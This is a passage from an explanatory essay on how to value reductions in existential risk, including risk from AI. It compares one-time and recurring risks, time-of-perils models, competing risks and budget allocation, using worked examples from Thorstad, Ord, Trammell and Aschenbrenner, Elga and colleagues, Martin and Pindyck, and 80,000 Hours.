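Ana, Ben and Carla have so far been measuring a danger that humanity faces once. If the same 10% risk returned every century, each of them would also have to say how long their solution lasts, because cutting the risk to 1% for one century achieves much less than keeping it at 1%. The difference between Ana's zero and Ben's 1%, which has hardly mattered until now, can then become enormous.

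### Risks faced once and risks that return

A recurring risk is one that humanity runs for as long as it stays in a certain situation. For example, a large asteroid is more likely to have hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029, because there is another year in which it could happen. A transition risk comes from passing into a new situation, and its size doesn't generally depend on how long the transition takes. According to *State vs. step risk*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, Nick Bostrom appears to have originated the distinction in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where he calls recurring risks "state risks" and transition risks "step risks". People have a reason to end their exposure to a recurring risk as soon as they can, but there is no general reason to hurry or delay a transition.

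The wiki entry gives AI as perhaps the clearest example of a transition risk. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to heart surgery. The patient might die on the operating table, but a patient who survives has a lower risk of dying on each later day. Bostrom thinks a successful superintelligence could also protect people from other dangers, for example by helping governments avoid war and counter new bioweapons. Toby Ord sees the whole present era similarly. He told the interviewer Andy Fitch that humanity is walking along a narrow ledge, and that he believes this is the most dangerous period it will ever go through. He was talking about all the risks that people have created, including AI.

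Nuclear weapons suggest a different pattern. Their danger outlasted the transition of their invention, and it still rises and falls with relations between the countries that have them. AI could be similar if other people could still build a dangerous superintelligence long after someone had built a safe one. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists several dangers besides a takeover by AI itself, including new weapons, such as drone swarms, and a takeover by whoever controls superintelligence. The temptation to seize power seems unlikely to disappear after the first few decades.

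Economists have modelled AI both ways. In the Jones model with a floor under the risk, society faces the danger once. Bostrom describes another Jones model, from 2024, in which AI speeds up economic growth but has a constant chance of causing extinction each year it runs. Bostrom's own model has a single launch date. He accepts that the real process may be gradual and spread across the economy, but he expects his reasoning to still apply.

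The disagreement is largely about whether the first superintelligent systems would prevent later ones from causing a catastrophe, and no current evidence settles this. AI might also pose both kinds of risk, with a large danger while people first build it and a smaller one in every century after that.

### Making one century safe

David Thorstad has studied recurring risks with what he calls the Simple Model. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, credits it to Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. The model assumes that every century of human existence has the same value v, that the risk r is the same in every century, and that any catastrophe means extinction, so nothing of value comes afterwards. The expected value of the future is then

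v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

Each term is the value of one century multiplied by the chance that humanity survives to the end of it. The whole future is worth four centuries if the risk is 20% per century, and 999 centuries if the risk is 0.1%.

Suppose a project removes a fraction f of this century's risk and does nothing about later centuries. If humanity reaches the end of this century, it will have had one century worth v, and it will have a future worth v(1 − r)/r ahead of it. These add up to v/r. The project raises the chance of getting there by f × r, so it is worth

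f × r × v/r = fv

The starting risk cancels out, so halving a 20% risk is worth half a century, the same as halving a 2% risk. Halving the 20% risk removes ten times as many percentage points, but each point protects a future that is a tenth as long.

Removing all of this century's risk means f = 1, so it is worth one century. Holding the risk at zero for N centuries is worth N centuries, because humanity is certain to survive those centuries and afterwards faces the same future as before.

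An evaluator who believes that humanity faces a 20% risk in every century can't also use 80,000 Hours' million future generations as the value at stake, because at that risk the expected future is four centuries long. On the Simple Model, removing one percentage point of this century's risk is worth 0.05v if the risk is always 20% and 0.5v if it is always 2%. Thorstad concludes that pessimism about recurring risk weakens the case for assigning astronomical value to reducing existential risk. A project that removed a trillionth of this century's risk would be worth a trillionth of a century's value, and he suggests that lifting several people out of poverty may be worth more.

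Future centuries could be better than this one or have more people. Thorstad therefore also lets the value of a century grow in proportion to the number of centuries that have passed, or to the square of that number. His *High risk, low reward*, a later version of the paper, adds cubic growth, which might describe a civilisation that settles planets in every direction at once. The next table gives the value of removing a tenth of this century's risk.

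| How the value of a century grows | r = 20% | r = 2% | r = 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| In proportion to time | 0.5v | 5v | 50v |
| With the square of time | 4.5v | 495v | 49,950v |
| With the cube of time | 60.5v | 73,505v | about 75 million v |

Rapid growth can make the project extremely valuable, but mostly for people who think the recurring risk is low. Thorstad urges caution about the last row, since demographers expect the population to shrink, and a civilisation would have to be very determined to keep expanding at that rate. He considers endless exponential growth implausible. If income per person kept growing at 2.1% a year, it would pass $10^100 within 110 centuries.

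In every cell, removing all of this century's risk would be worth exactly ten times as much as removing a tenth of it. The choice of endpoint therefore still cancels out, as it does for a transition risk, provided the project affects only one century.

### The same cut in every century

A permanent cut gives humanity a better chance of surviving this century and also makes the expected future longer. If a project lowers the risk from r to (1 − f)r in every century, the value of the future rises from v/r − v to v/((1 − f)r) − v. The gain is

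f/(1 − f) × v/r

With a starting risk of 20%, v/r is five centuries, which gives these results:

| Permanent cut | New risk per century | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 5/9 v |
| 50% | 10% | 5v |
| 90% | 2% | 45v |
| 99% | 0.2% | 495v |
| 99.5% | 0.1% | 995v |
| 100% | 0% | No upper limit |

Halving this risk is worth far less than half as much as solving the problem. If the risk per century stays constant at r, the average time until a catastrophe is 1/r centuries, so each halving of the risk doubles the wait. Cutting the risk from 20% to 10% therefore adds five centuries, while cutting it from 0.2% to 0.1% adds 500.

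The 80,000 Hours rubric can't represent this, because it gives a 10% chance of solving a whole problem the same score as a certain 10% reduction. Suppose solving the problem means permanently lowering the risk from 20% to 0.1%. A 10% chance of doing so is worth 99.5v, while a certain reduction of a tenth as much, to 18.01%, is worth 0.55v. The gamble is about 180 times as valuable, a difference of 4.5 points on the rubric's scale. If solving the problem means reducing the risk to zero, no certain partial reduction can be worth as much as the gamble.

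The endpoint also no longer cancels out, because the percentage points are not all worth the same. The true value of a permanent cut from 20% to 19% is 0.26v. The next table shows the value the three-factor formula would give for that cut under different endpoints.

| Endpoint, per century | Value of a complete solution | Value credited to a one-point cut | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5v | 0.5v | 1.9 times |
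| 1% | 95v | 5v | 19 times |
| 0.1% | 995v | 50v | 190 times |
| 0% | No upper limit | No upper limit | No upper limit |

With the zero endpoint, the formula gives an infinite value to every project that makes even a tiny permanent difference. This answer is wrong even though the scorer uses the same endpoint, r*, for both scale and solvability.

One way round the problem is to value a small amount of progress directly, which needs no endpoint. At a constant risk r, a small permanent reduction is worth v/r² per unit of risk removed, or about 0.25v per percentage point when r is 20%. This doesn't help with an all-or-nothing project, such as a treaty that would either hold forever or fail. Such a project has to be valued at its actual outcomes.

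"No upper limit" also assumes that the future never ends. If humanity can last at most the ten million centuries of Bostrom's 2013 calculation, it could expect all ten million with zero risk, and about a thousand with a constant risk of 0.1% per century. Even at 0.01% per century, the tightest of the bounds on natural extinction risk, it could expect only about ten thousand. The risk would have to fall to about one in a hundred million per century before humanity could expect 95% of the time available. How low the risk must be therefore depends on how long people expect the future to last.

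Thorstad doubts that anyone could permanently reduce existential risk. He accepts that institutions founded today might lower it for several centuries, but questions whether they would still have successors in millions of years. He knows of no proposal that could eliminate the risk forever. In his work on the mathematics of existential risk, Thorstad argues that people can affect the risk in their own century and the next few, but have much less control over it in distant centuries. This is one reason he recalculated the cost-effectiveness of biosecurity spending. He also suspects that infinite values would be a poor guide to action, because even a tiny chance of infinite value would outweigh everything else.

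These are good reasons not to credit ordinary projects with permanent results, but they don't make the value of a cut in risk proportional to its size. If the cut lasts a thousand centuries instead of for ever, the last percentage points are still worth much more than the first.

### One dangerous century and a safer future

People who give high estimates of existential risk often believe that the danger will pass. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis, after a phrase of the astronomer Carl Sagan. His model has N dangerous centuries with a risk of r in each, followed by a lower risk q in every later century. The safe future is worth S = v(1 − q)/q to anyone who reaches it. Removing a fraction f of this century's risk is then worth

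fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + f × r(1 − r)^(N−1) × S

The first part is the benefit during the dangerous centuries and can't exceed v. The second part is the better chance of reaching the safe future, and it can be very large.

If one century carries a 20% risk and each later century carries 0.1%, S is 999v. Removing the 20% risk entirely is then worth 0.2v + 199.8v, or 200v. Cutting it to the later background rate of 0.1% is worth 199v, which is only 0.5% less. A half solution is worth 100v, exactly half as much as removing the risk entirely.

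If the 20% risk recurs instead, permanently cutting it to 0.1% is worth 995v, while the value of permanently cutting it to zero has no upper limit. The choice between zero and a background rate therefore matters a great deal when the risk keeps returning and the solution is supposed to last. If either condition is false, an evaluator can use whichever endpoint is more convenient.

The table applies the three definitions to the stipulated 10% risk from AI. The middle column assumes that humanity faces the 10% risk once and then a risk of 0.1% per century. The last column assumes that the 10% risk returns every century and that each person's solution is permanent.

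| Endpoint | Risk faced once | Risk that returns |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's zero | 100v | No upper limit |
| Ben's 1% | 90v | 90v |
| Carla's 6% | 40v | 6.7v |

Ben's two figures match by coincidence. The values in the middle column are proportional to the percentage points removed. In the last column, Ben's solution is worth more than thirteen times as much as Carla's, and Ana's is worth more than any multiple of either.

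If AI posed both a one-time risk during the transition and a smaller recurring risk afterwards, the smaller one could matter more. Getting safely through a transition with a 10% risk would be worth 100v if AI then posed a 0.1% risk in every later century. Eliminating that 0.1% risk forever would be worth more, but nobody knows how to do it.

The middle column doesn't depend on caring about future generations. Bostrom's paper counts only the interests of people alive now. He assumes they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence, and about 1,400 if they survive its launch, because medicine could then keep everyone's chance of dying as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. Removing a 10% launch risk would add 140 years to their life expectancy, and cutting it to 1% would add 126, which is again a ratio of ten to nine. (By the same reckoning, Bostrom finds that launching immediately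 gives them longer lives on average than never launching, as long as the risk of universal death is below about 97%. Someone who also counted future generations would not accept a risk that high on this argument.)

Reducing this century's risk is worth less the longer the dangerous period lasts. Thorstad calculates the value of removing a tenth of this century's 20% risk when the risk after the dangerous period is 0.1% per century. The value is 16v if the danger lasts two centuries, 2.8v if it lasts ten, and 0.1v if it lasts fifty. If the later risk is 1% per century, the value is only 1.6v even when the danger lasts two centuries. He compares this with a person who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend but can expect a long life afterward. That person should do a lot to survive the weekend. Someone who faces the same daily risk for a year will almost certainly die before it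 ends, and would do better to enjoy the time left.

Proportionality also starts to fail over a long dangerous period. If the risk is 20% per century for ten centuries and 0.1% afterwards, removing it from all ten is worth about 898v. Halving it in all ten is worth about 243v, which is 27% as much. Cutting it to the background rate of 0.1% in all ten is worth 888v, so going all the way to zero still adds little. A danger that lasts several centuries is therefore enough to make half solutions worth much less than half of a complete one, but the last tenth of a percentage point is decisive only if the danger never ends.

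### Security without reaching zero

The post *What is existential security* collects passages from *The Precipice* in which Ord describes the goal as "a place where existential risk is low and stays low". He thinks humanity should bring this century's risk down to a very low level and keep reducing it afterwards. He calls zero risk an impossible target and warns that trying to reach it may be counterproductive. He compares the total risk to a budget that every generation draws on and none can replenish.

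The second step is essential. If the risk fell to 1% per century and stayed there, humanity would last another hundred centuries on average. Ord points out that this is only 5% of the time it has survived already. But if the risk fell by a tenth in each successive century, from 1% to 0.9% to 0.81% and so on, the chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe would be about 90.5%. If it halved each century, the chance would be about 98%:

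(1 − 0.01) × (1 − 0.005) × (1 − 0.0025) × … ≈ 0.98

Survival remains possible because the risks add up to a finite total. If the risk starts at 1% and halves each period, the sum 1% + 0.5% + 0.25% + … never exceeds 2%, so the chance that a catastrophe ever happens is at most 2%.

Even if a risk keeps falling, that may not be enough to solve it completely. If the risk were 1% this century, half of 1% in the next, a third of 1% in the one after, and so on, the risk per century would approach zero, but the sum of the risks would grow without limit, so a catastrophe would eventually be certain. Humanity would still have about an 85% chance of lasting ten million centuries.

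Ord's idea suggests a better way to define a solution to a recurring risk. Ben could say that the problem is solved when the risk is 1% and halving every century. Over ten million centuries, that would be worth about 98% as much as Ana's permanent zero. A risk of 1% that never fell would be worth only 99 of those centuries. Because both versions start at 1%, an evaluator has to state the whole path of a recurring risk, not just a single figure for the endpoint, to distinguish a nearly complete solution from one that achieves almost nothing by comparison.

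The post adds that a constant risk would also be acceptable if it were low enough for the time available. At 1 in 100 trillion per year, the total risk over a trillion years would be about 1%.

Keeping a risk on a downward path may not require ever greater effort. Ord notes that some achievements, such as a better understanding of the dangers or institutions built to manage them, lower the risk in many centuries at once. The number of dangerous technologies to invent may also be limited, in which case new ones would eventually stop arriving.

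### Whether the danger will pass

The economists Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell have tried to work out what would make the risk fall in this way. In a 2020 model, Aschenbrenner divides the economy into a sector that produces consumer goods, which raises the risk, and one that produces safety, which lowers it. As people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives and they would lose more in a catastrophe, so they move workers and research into safety. If the benefit of extra consumption falls quickly enough, and consumption doesn't raise the risk much faster than safety lowers it, a society that makes the best use of its resources has a real chance of surviving for billions of years. The risk rises and then falls, like pollution in a country that industrialises and later cleans up its air, a pattern economists call an environmental Kuznets curve.

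In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) first model a world without safety policy, where each level of technology carries some recurring risk. Faster progress means less time at each level, so it lowers the chance that a catastrophe ever happens. For example, if a stage carries a 10% risk per century, humanity would face a total risk of 19% by spending two centuries there, but 10% by spending one. For humanity to have a chance of lasting indefinitely, the recurring risk has to approach zero as technology advances.

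When the model includes safety policy, lasting survival is possible even if technology keeps getting more dangerous forever, provided safety spending is effective enough. For example, if a 1% advance in technology raises the risk by 1%, a 1% increase in safety spending has to lower it by more than 1%. The condition is stricter when each new technology also brings a transition risk, because safety spending then has to outweigh the danger of inventing technologies as well as the danger of having them. Faster technological progress doesn't shorten exposure to a transition risk as it does to a recurring one.

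Thorstad considers the 2020 model one of the best arguments for a time of perils, but he isn't convinced. People who think existential risk is high usually think so because technology has become so destructive. Future technology will be far more powerful, so the same reasoning might lead them to expect more danger, not less. In *High risk, low reward* he examines three reasons for expecting the opposite:

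- **Greater wisdom.** Ord hopes that humanity will mature as a civilisation and acquire virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad finds the mechanism unclear. A few countries already contain more than 5% of the world's people, so uniting the world would increase the population that such a government cares about by a factor of at most twenty. He argues that this could make reducing the risk at most twenty times as important to it, well short of what the hypothesis needs.
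- **Greater wealth.** The 2020 model blames consumption for the risk, whereas the feared catastrophes from AI and engineered pandemics come from technology. Safety research can also create danger. A method for deflecting asteroids away from the Earth could be used to send one towards it. And safety benefits every country whether or not it pays, so governments will probably spend less than the model's ideal society would.
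- **Settling space.** People on several planets would be safer from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts all natural risk at about 1 in 10,000 this century, compared with 1 in 6 for existential risk as a whole. Thorstad doubts that a superintelligent machine which had taken over the Earth would be defeated by a few colonists on Mars.

Later work answers some of this. The 2024 model treats technology as a cause of risk, so it no longer depends on consumption being the cause. Its first result doesn't require governments to spend wisely either, but it does assume that very advanced technology is safe, which is the point in dispute. In the abstract of a newer version, posted in Marginal Revolution's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), Trammell and Aschenbrenner criticise earlier studies for assuming that a society that stopped developing technology would be perfectly safe. If any risky technology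 already exists, standing still prolongs the exposure. They find that the growth rate that minimises total risk is typically above zero and could easily be high. These theoretical results show what would have to be true for the danger to pass, but they don't measure whether safety spending is powerful enough.

Thorstad leaves aside the argument that AI itself could end the time of perils, perhaps by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage every other risk. He says in a footnote that the issues are too difficult to settle in one paper. Bostrom's 2026 paper relies on a milder version, in which superintelligence helps people coordinate and defend themselves. He also says the risk from other technologies is likely to grow if nobody builds superintelligence. He gives plausible examples of how superintelligence could help but doesn't show that the remaining risk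 would be as low as 0.1% per century. Control by a single entity would also create the danger of human takeover that *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes.

The time of perils hypothesis can affect an evaluator's estimate even if they think it is probably false. Suppose an evaluator gives it a one-in-ten chance and otherwise expects a 20% risk in every century forever. Removing this century's risk is worth 200v if the hypothesis is true and v if it is false, so the expected value is 20.9v, nearly all of it from the case the evaluator thinks is unlikely. Thorstad's doubts have reduced the value by about nine tenths, but the evaluator would have to be about 99% confident that the danger will never pass for the value to fall below 3v.

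## How other catastrophes change the value of removing one

Removing a 10% risk that AI destroys humanity adds ten percentage points to humanity's chance of survival only if nothing else can destroy it. People who escape an AI catastrophe could still die in an engineered pandemic a few years later. Demographers call this the problem of competing risks. For example, a cure for cancer would add less to life expectancy than the number of cancer deaths suggests, because some of the people it saved would soon die of heart disease.

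### Survival as a product

Suppose the other-cause risk, meaning the chance of catastrophe from everything except AI, is 8% and is independent of the risk from AI. Humanity has to get through both dangers, so its chance of survival is

(1 − 0.10) × (1 − 0.08) = 0.828

Removing the AI risk adds more to the chance of survival if other risks have already been removed. While the 8% risk from other catastrophes remains, removing the AI risk raises the chance of survival from 82.8% to 92%, a gain of 9.2 points. If somebody else has already removed that 8% risk, survival starts at 90% and removing the AI risk adds the full 10 points.

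| Risk | Points gained by removing it first | Points gained by removing it last |
|---|---|---|
| AI (10%) | 9.2 | 10 |
| Everything else (8%) | 7.2 | 8 |
| Sum | 16.4 | 18 |

Removing both adds 17.2 points, which matches neither column's sum, because there is a 0.8% chance (10% of 8%) that both catastrophes would have happened. In those cases, removing only one saves nobody. The "first" column leaves these cases out, and the "last" column counts them twice. Dividing the 0.8 points equally gives 9.6 for AI and 7.6 for everything else, which add up to 17.2.

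With risks this small, the order makes little difference. But if the risk from other causes were 90%, removing the AI risk would raise humanity's chance of surviving by one percentage point, from 9% to 10%. In nine out of ten cases where the project prevented an AI catastrophe, something else would destroy humanity anyway.

Safety therefore has increasing returns in a very dangerous world. If humanity faced three independent risks of 50% each, its chance of survival would be 12.5%. Removing the risks one at a time would raise it to 25%, then 50%, then 100%, so the last removal would add four times as much as the first.

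The product rule does not account for when in the period a catastrophe happens. If AI would have destroyed humanity in 2040 and a pandemic would have done so in 2090, preventing the AI catastrophe gives people another fifty years, but this counts as no gain under the rule.

Write b for the other-cause risk. If it is independent of the AI risk, moving from the starting risk to the endpoint adds

(r0 − r*) × (1 − b)

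to the chance of survival. With b at 8%, Ana's solution adds 9.2 points, Ben's 8.3 and Carla's 3.7. The other risks shrink all three by the same proportion, so the choice of endpoint cancels out just as it did before.

### Contributions to total risk

Toby Ord's definition of importance in *The Precipice* takes account of other risks. According to *A critique of The Precipice*, which four participants in a "red team" exercise wrote for the Effective Altruism Forum, Ord says we can usually treat an existential risk's importance as the amount it contributes to total risk. The forum's wiki entry *Total existential risk* says this works if existential catastrophes differ in probability but hardly at all in severity. It gives two exceptions. A catastrophe that created astronomical suffering could be much worse than extinction. And some risks, such as those from AI, are more likely in futures that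 could also go extremely well, so judging AI only by its contribution to total risk would leave out the good it might do.

The definition doesn't specify whether AI contributes 9.2, 9.6 or 10 points to a total risk of 17.2%. The choice can affect how resources are allocated. Under Ord's Principle of Proportionality, the world should divide its resources among risks in proportion to their contributions when the risks are equally tractable or nobody knows which is more so. (Ord credits the idea to Owen Cotton-Barratt, but the critique traced it to an article that offers it as a conjecture without a proof.) With risks of 10% from AI and 8% from another source, AI gets about 56% of the resources whichever figures we use. If the other risk is 90%, AI gets about 1% when each contribution is measured by removing that risk first, and 10% when it is measured by removing that risk last.

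For independent risks, the gain from removing one first is proportional to its odds, r ÷ (1 − r), rather than its probability, r. The critique's example compares a 1 in 6 chance of extinction from AI with a 1 in 100,000 chance from an asteroid. Its estimate that removing the AI risk would be at least 17,000 times as valuable is roughly the ratio of the probabilities, but the ratio of the odds is 20,000.

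The critique describes Ord's mathematics of combined risks as very solid and says it reveals some counterintuitive results. In Appendix D of his book, Ord notes that, according to the Princeton philosopher Adam Elga, one risk has very little effect on the value of reducing another when all the risks are close to zero.

Correlation between the two catastrophes changes how often both would happen. The next table varies this overlap and keeps the risks at 10% and 8%.

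| How the risks are related | Chance that both would happen | Total risk | Gain from removing AI first | Gain from removing the other first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They never coincide | 0% | 18% | 10 | 8 |
| They are independent | 0.8% | 17.2% | 9.2 | 7.2 |
| The other strikes only where AI would too | 8% | 10% | 2 | 0 |

Positive correlation lowers the total risk, but it also lowers the gain from removing either danger alone. Such correlation seems likely when dangers share a cause. Governments that can't cooperate, for example, would probably manage both AI and biological weapons badly. A project that improved cooperation could reduce both risks, and an evaluator who counted only the fall in AI risk would undervalue it.

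### How people divide a budget between risks

Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, worked out the best way to spend a fixed budget on several independent risks, then tested whether people spend it that way. In their model, humanity has a baseline chance s of surviving each risk. Spending v on a risk raises that chance to s + av, where a is the risk's "addressability", the improvement per unit spent. The budget is too small to remove any risk completely, and the aim is to maximise the product of the survival chances.

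The best strategy depends on the ratio s/a, called complacency. A low ratio means that humanity is likely to succumb to the risk, that money does a lot to reduce it, or both. An extra dollar raises the overall chance of survival by a proportion a/(s + av), which equals 1/(s/a + v). The first money should therefore go to the risk with the lowest ratio. As spending on it grows, s/a + v rises until it equals the ratio of the next risk. After that, each extra dollar should be split equally between the two. If any money is left when s/a + v for both reaches the ratio of a third risk, the split should include that risk too.

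A risk deserves more money when money reduces it easily. Less intuitively, it also deserves more, other things being equal, when humanity is less likely to survive it. Elga and colleagues give the example of two catastrophes with survival chances of 4% and 40%. Raising the 4% to 9% is better than raising the 40% to 80% because it multiplies the chance of surviving both by 2.25 instead of 2, which gives 3.6% (9% × 40%) rather than 3.2% (4% × 80%).

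Their experiments put Americans recruited online in the role of executive director of an organisation that works to reduce existential risk. Each participant saw six problems from a set of 120. In each problem, they divided a hypothetical $100 million among three projects, each addressing a different disaster. They were told the probability of each disaster and how much spending the whole budget on it would reduce that probability. The goal was to minimise the chance that any of the three disasters happened. Of the 1,199 people recruited for the first experiment, 783 completed it and passed an attention check.

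Participants spread the money too evenly. Entropy, one measure of evenness, is 0 if all the money goes to one project and about 1.10 if each of the three projects gets a third. The best allocations averaged 0.83, and the participants' averaged 1.03. Participants gave more to risks that money could reduce easily, but too little to the ones humanity was least likely to survive.

Elga and colleagues found that a rule of thumb that weighs survival chances and addressability separately, instead of dividing one by the other, described participants' choices fairly well. When fitted to those choices, the rule gave survival chances a weight of 0.97 and addressability a weight of 2.39. When fitted to the best allocations, it gave them weights of 3.63 and 2.98. Participants therefore gave slightly too little weight to addressability and far too little to survival chances. They weren't simply adding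 up the survival chances, since anyone doing that would put all the money on the most addressable risk.

A second experiment tested whether the wording had caused the first experiment's result. One version described each project by how much it would raise the chance of avoiding a disaster, and 797 people completed it and passed the attention check. Another version also showed the factor by which the whole budget would multiply that chance, which supplies the information in the ratio. In that version, 59% of the 1,203 recruits failed the attention check, leaving 492. The two experiments had 2,072 participants in total.

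Neither version helped. The correlation between the average choices and the best ones was 0.74 in the first experiment and 0.52 in both new versions. Elga and colleagues also report a test that found no difference in mean allocations, but it could not have detected one, because the three shares of a budget always add up to 100%. A regression designed for shares of a total also found no significant effect of wording.

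The participants were members of the public, and Elga and colleagues want to see the results repeated with policymakers. They also acknowledge that real-world returns usually diminish. They recommend showing decision-makers several complete ways of dividing the budget, each labelled with its effect on the chance that any catastrophe happens, rather than asking them to compare projects one by one, as shoppers compare prices per ounce.

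### When every risk is small

The experiments used survival chances from 1% to 99%, so survival was very unlikely in some of the imaginary worlds. When Elga posted the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, Vasco Grilo pointed out that humanity's overall chance of survival in its illustrated example was only 0.0774%. He thought the real chance of surviving in the near term was close to 100%. If so, the combined gain from reducing several risks is close to the sum of the separate gains, and a funder can pick the project that removes the most percentage points of risk per dollar.

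Elga agreed that the effect matters very little when every risk is near zero. Grilo replied that 10% was low enough for this to hold. If two risks are each at most 10%, reducing one by a percentage point adds at least 0.9 points to the chance of survival.

Elga then compared two risks with survival chances of 90% and 99%. Raising the 90% chance slightly adds 10% more to the overall chance of survival than raising the 99% chance by the same amount. If the lower chance were 80%, raising it would add about 24% more. He concluded that the difference is modest for risks with survival chances above 90%.

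His formula is enough to compare two existential risks. Even the 24% advantage is worth less than 0.2 points on the 80,000 Hours rubric, far less than the organisation would treat as meaningful. The difference is even smaller for the stipulated risks. Suppose that spending a whole budget on either the 10% AI risk or the 8% other-cause risk would reduce it by five percentage points. The optimal split puts 70% of the money into AI, which brings the chance of surviving each danger to 93.5%. Overall survival is then only 0.01 percentage points higher than with an equal split.

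Grilo's simplification is less reliable if there are many risks. With ten other independent risks of 10% each, humanity has only a 35% chance of surviving them all, so removing the AI risk adds 3.5 percentage points to the overall chance of survival rather than 10. Removing any of the others adds the same 3.5 points, so the ranking among them doesn't change. But removing any one of them is now worth about a third as much compared with something like malaria treatment, which helps people within a few years.

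### Catastrophes that people survive

The product rule makes each risk less important as the others grow. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, found the opposite for disasters that leave people alive but poorer. They measure a society's willingness to pay to avert one completely as the largest share of consumption it would give up, now and forever.

In the simplest example, two catastrophes are certain to happen at a future date unless averted, and each would halve consumption. Consumption today is 1. Welfare is minus the sum of 1/C today and 1/C at the future date, where C is consumption, so each loss reduces welfare more when people are already poor. If both catastrophes happen, future consumption falls to a quarter and welfare is −(1 + 4) = −5. Averting one leaves future consumption at a half and raises welfare to −3, before subtracting what society pays to avert it.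 Giving up 40% of consumption in both periods would bring welfare back down to −5, so 40% is the most society would pay to avert one catastrophe.

If only one catastrophe threatened, the same reasoning gives 33%. The second catastrophe raises the value of averting the first because it would leave people poorer, so they would have more need of what the first would take. Martin and Pindyck call the other catastrophes "background risk", a term unrelated to Ben's background endpoint. The result holds only if people's aversion to risk is above a certain level, as standard economic estimates suggest it is, and if people survive. Extinction would leave nobody to value the remaining consumption, so the risks from other causes in the AI example still lower the value of removing the risk from AI.

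A society would also pay less to avert two catastrophes together than the sum of what it would pay to avert each alone. It would give up 40% of consumption to avert either one, but only 60% to avert both, because further sacrifices are more painful once it has already given up 40%. This can make it best to avert one catastrophe and accept the other. If averting each costs 35% of consumption, each project passes an ordinary cost-benefit test on its own, yet welfare is −5 if the society averts neither catastrophe, −4.62 if it averts one and −4.73 if it averts both.

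Martin and Pindyck's general rule is that benefits add and costs multiply. They convert each willingness to pay into B, the proportional loss of utility that paying it would cause, and each actual cost into K in the same way. The society should then choose the set of catastrophes that maximises

(1 + the sum of the Bs) ÷ (the product of the (1 + K)s)

Dealing with the worst catastrophe first can lead to averting the wrong set. In one of their examples, averting catastrophe A has a benefit (B) of 1 and a cost (K) of 0.5, while averting each of two smaller catastrophes has a B of 0.6 and a K of 0.25. If only one is averted, A is the best choice, with a score of 1.33. Averting all three scores 1.37. The best choice overall is to avert only the two smaller ones, which scores 1.41, and a planner who began by averting A would miss it.

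They also apply the rule to seven catastrophes, using figures they call rough and largely illustrative. At a moderate level of risk aversion, the society should avert a mega-virus, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods and storms, but not a climate catastrophe or earthquakes. At a higher level, it should avert the climate catastrophe and drop bioterrorism and storms. At both levels, each of the seven would be worth averting if it were the only project. At the higher level, the amounts the society would pay to avert each catastrophe on its own add up to 91% of consumption, but it would pay only 44% to avert all seven together.

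Many catastrophes can't be averted completely, so Martin and Pindyck also consider making one less frequent. A society would pay more than half as much to halve a catastrophe's frequency as to eliminate it. At the moderate level of risk aversion, for example, a society that would give up half its consumption to eliminate the catastrophe would give up a third to halve its frequency. This is the reverse of the result for a permanent cut in a recurring extinction risk.

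How far a society should reduce each catastrophe depends on how the cost of further reductions changes. If each further reduction costs the same proportion of consumption as the last, the society should generally avert some catastrophes completely, ignore others, and partly reduce at most one. If the first reductions are almost free and the last ones are prohibitively expensive, it should partly reduce all of them. If a single policy would prevent both nuclear terrorism and bioterrorism, Martin and Pindyck treat the two as one catastrophe with a combined frequency.

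### Stating which other risks remain

For an extinction risk that is independent of the others, the formula for scale becomes

scale = (r0 − r*) × (1 − b) × value at stake

Using Ana's zero endpoint, the stipulated 10% risk from AI then has these scores on the 80,000 Hours rubric:

| Other-cause risk (b) | Survival gained by removing the AI risk (points) | Scale score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 16 |
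| 8% | 9.2 | 15.9 |
| 50% | 5 | 15.4 |
| 90% | 1 | 14 |
| 99% | 0.1 | 12 |

Leaving out b makes little difference if you accept Ord's estimates, which put the other risks at about 9%. But for a pessimist who sees a 90% chance that something else will destroy humanity, leaving it out makes the AI problem look ten times as large as it is.

The value at stake has to be the value of a future in which humanity has also survived the other dangers. If an evaluator has already reduced that value to account for the risk of a pandemic or nuclear war this century, multiplying by 1 − b counts that risk twice.

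The right b also depends on who is deciding. A donor choosing one project should use the risk likely to remain after everyone else's efforts, which may be lower than today's. A government planning to tackle several risks together should value their combined reduction. For instance, 80,000 Hours gives a 16 to eliminating the risk of both nuclear war and pandemics, and that score can't be split into one for each risk without specifying what happens to the other. A complete entry for AI would read something like "15.9, for a fall from 10% to zero with other risks at 8%".

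## What the endpoint does to comparisons between problems

The 2026 list of problems from 80,000 Hours puts loss of control over AI, AI-enabled power grabs and pandemics first. It doesn't say what solving any of them would mean, and it has no entries like "15.9, for a fall from 10% to zero". 80,000 Hours believes extra work on the most pressing problems can do 100 to 1,000 times as much good as extra work on a familiar cause such as education in rich countries, but it is "pretty sure" that its exact ordering is wrong in some ways.

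### AI and global health in the 80,000 Hours ranking

Benjamin Todd, co-founder of 80,000 Hours, explains the ranking in *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem*. He says that AI risks receive less than 1% as much investment as global health, and that because their scale is existential, working on them is plausibly 100 times more impactful.

A note in the 80,000 Hours version of the essay explains the figure of 100. If the two problems were similar in scale and returns were logarithmic, extra work on the one with a hundredth of the resources would be about 100 times as effective. To estimate the scale of AI risk, the note treats a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe as 800 million deaths, a tenth of the people now alive. Because it counts the whole 10%, it implicitly assumes Ana's zero endpoint. Ben would count 720 million deaths and Carla 320 million.

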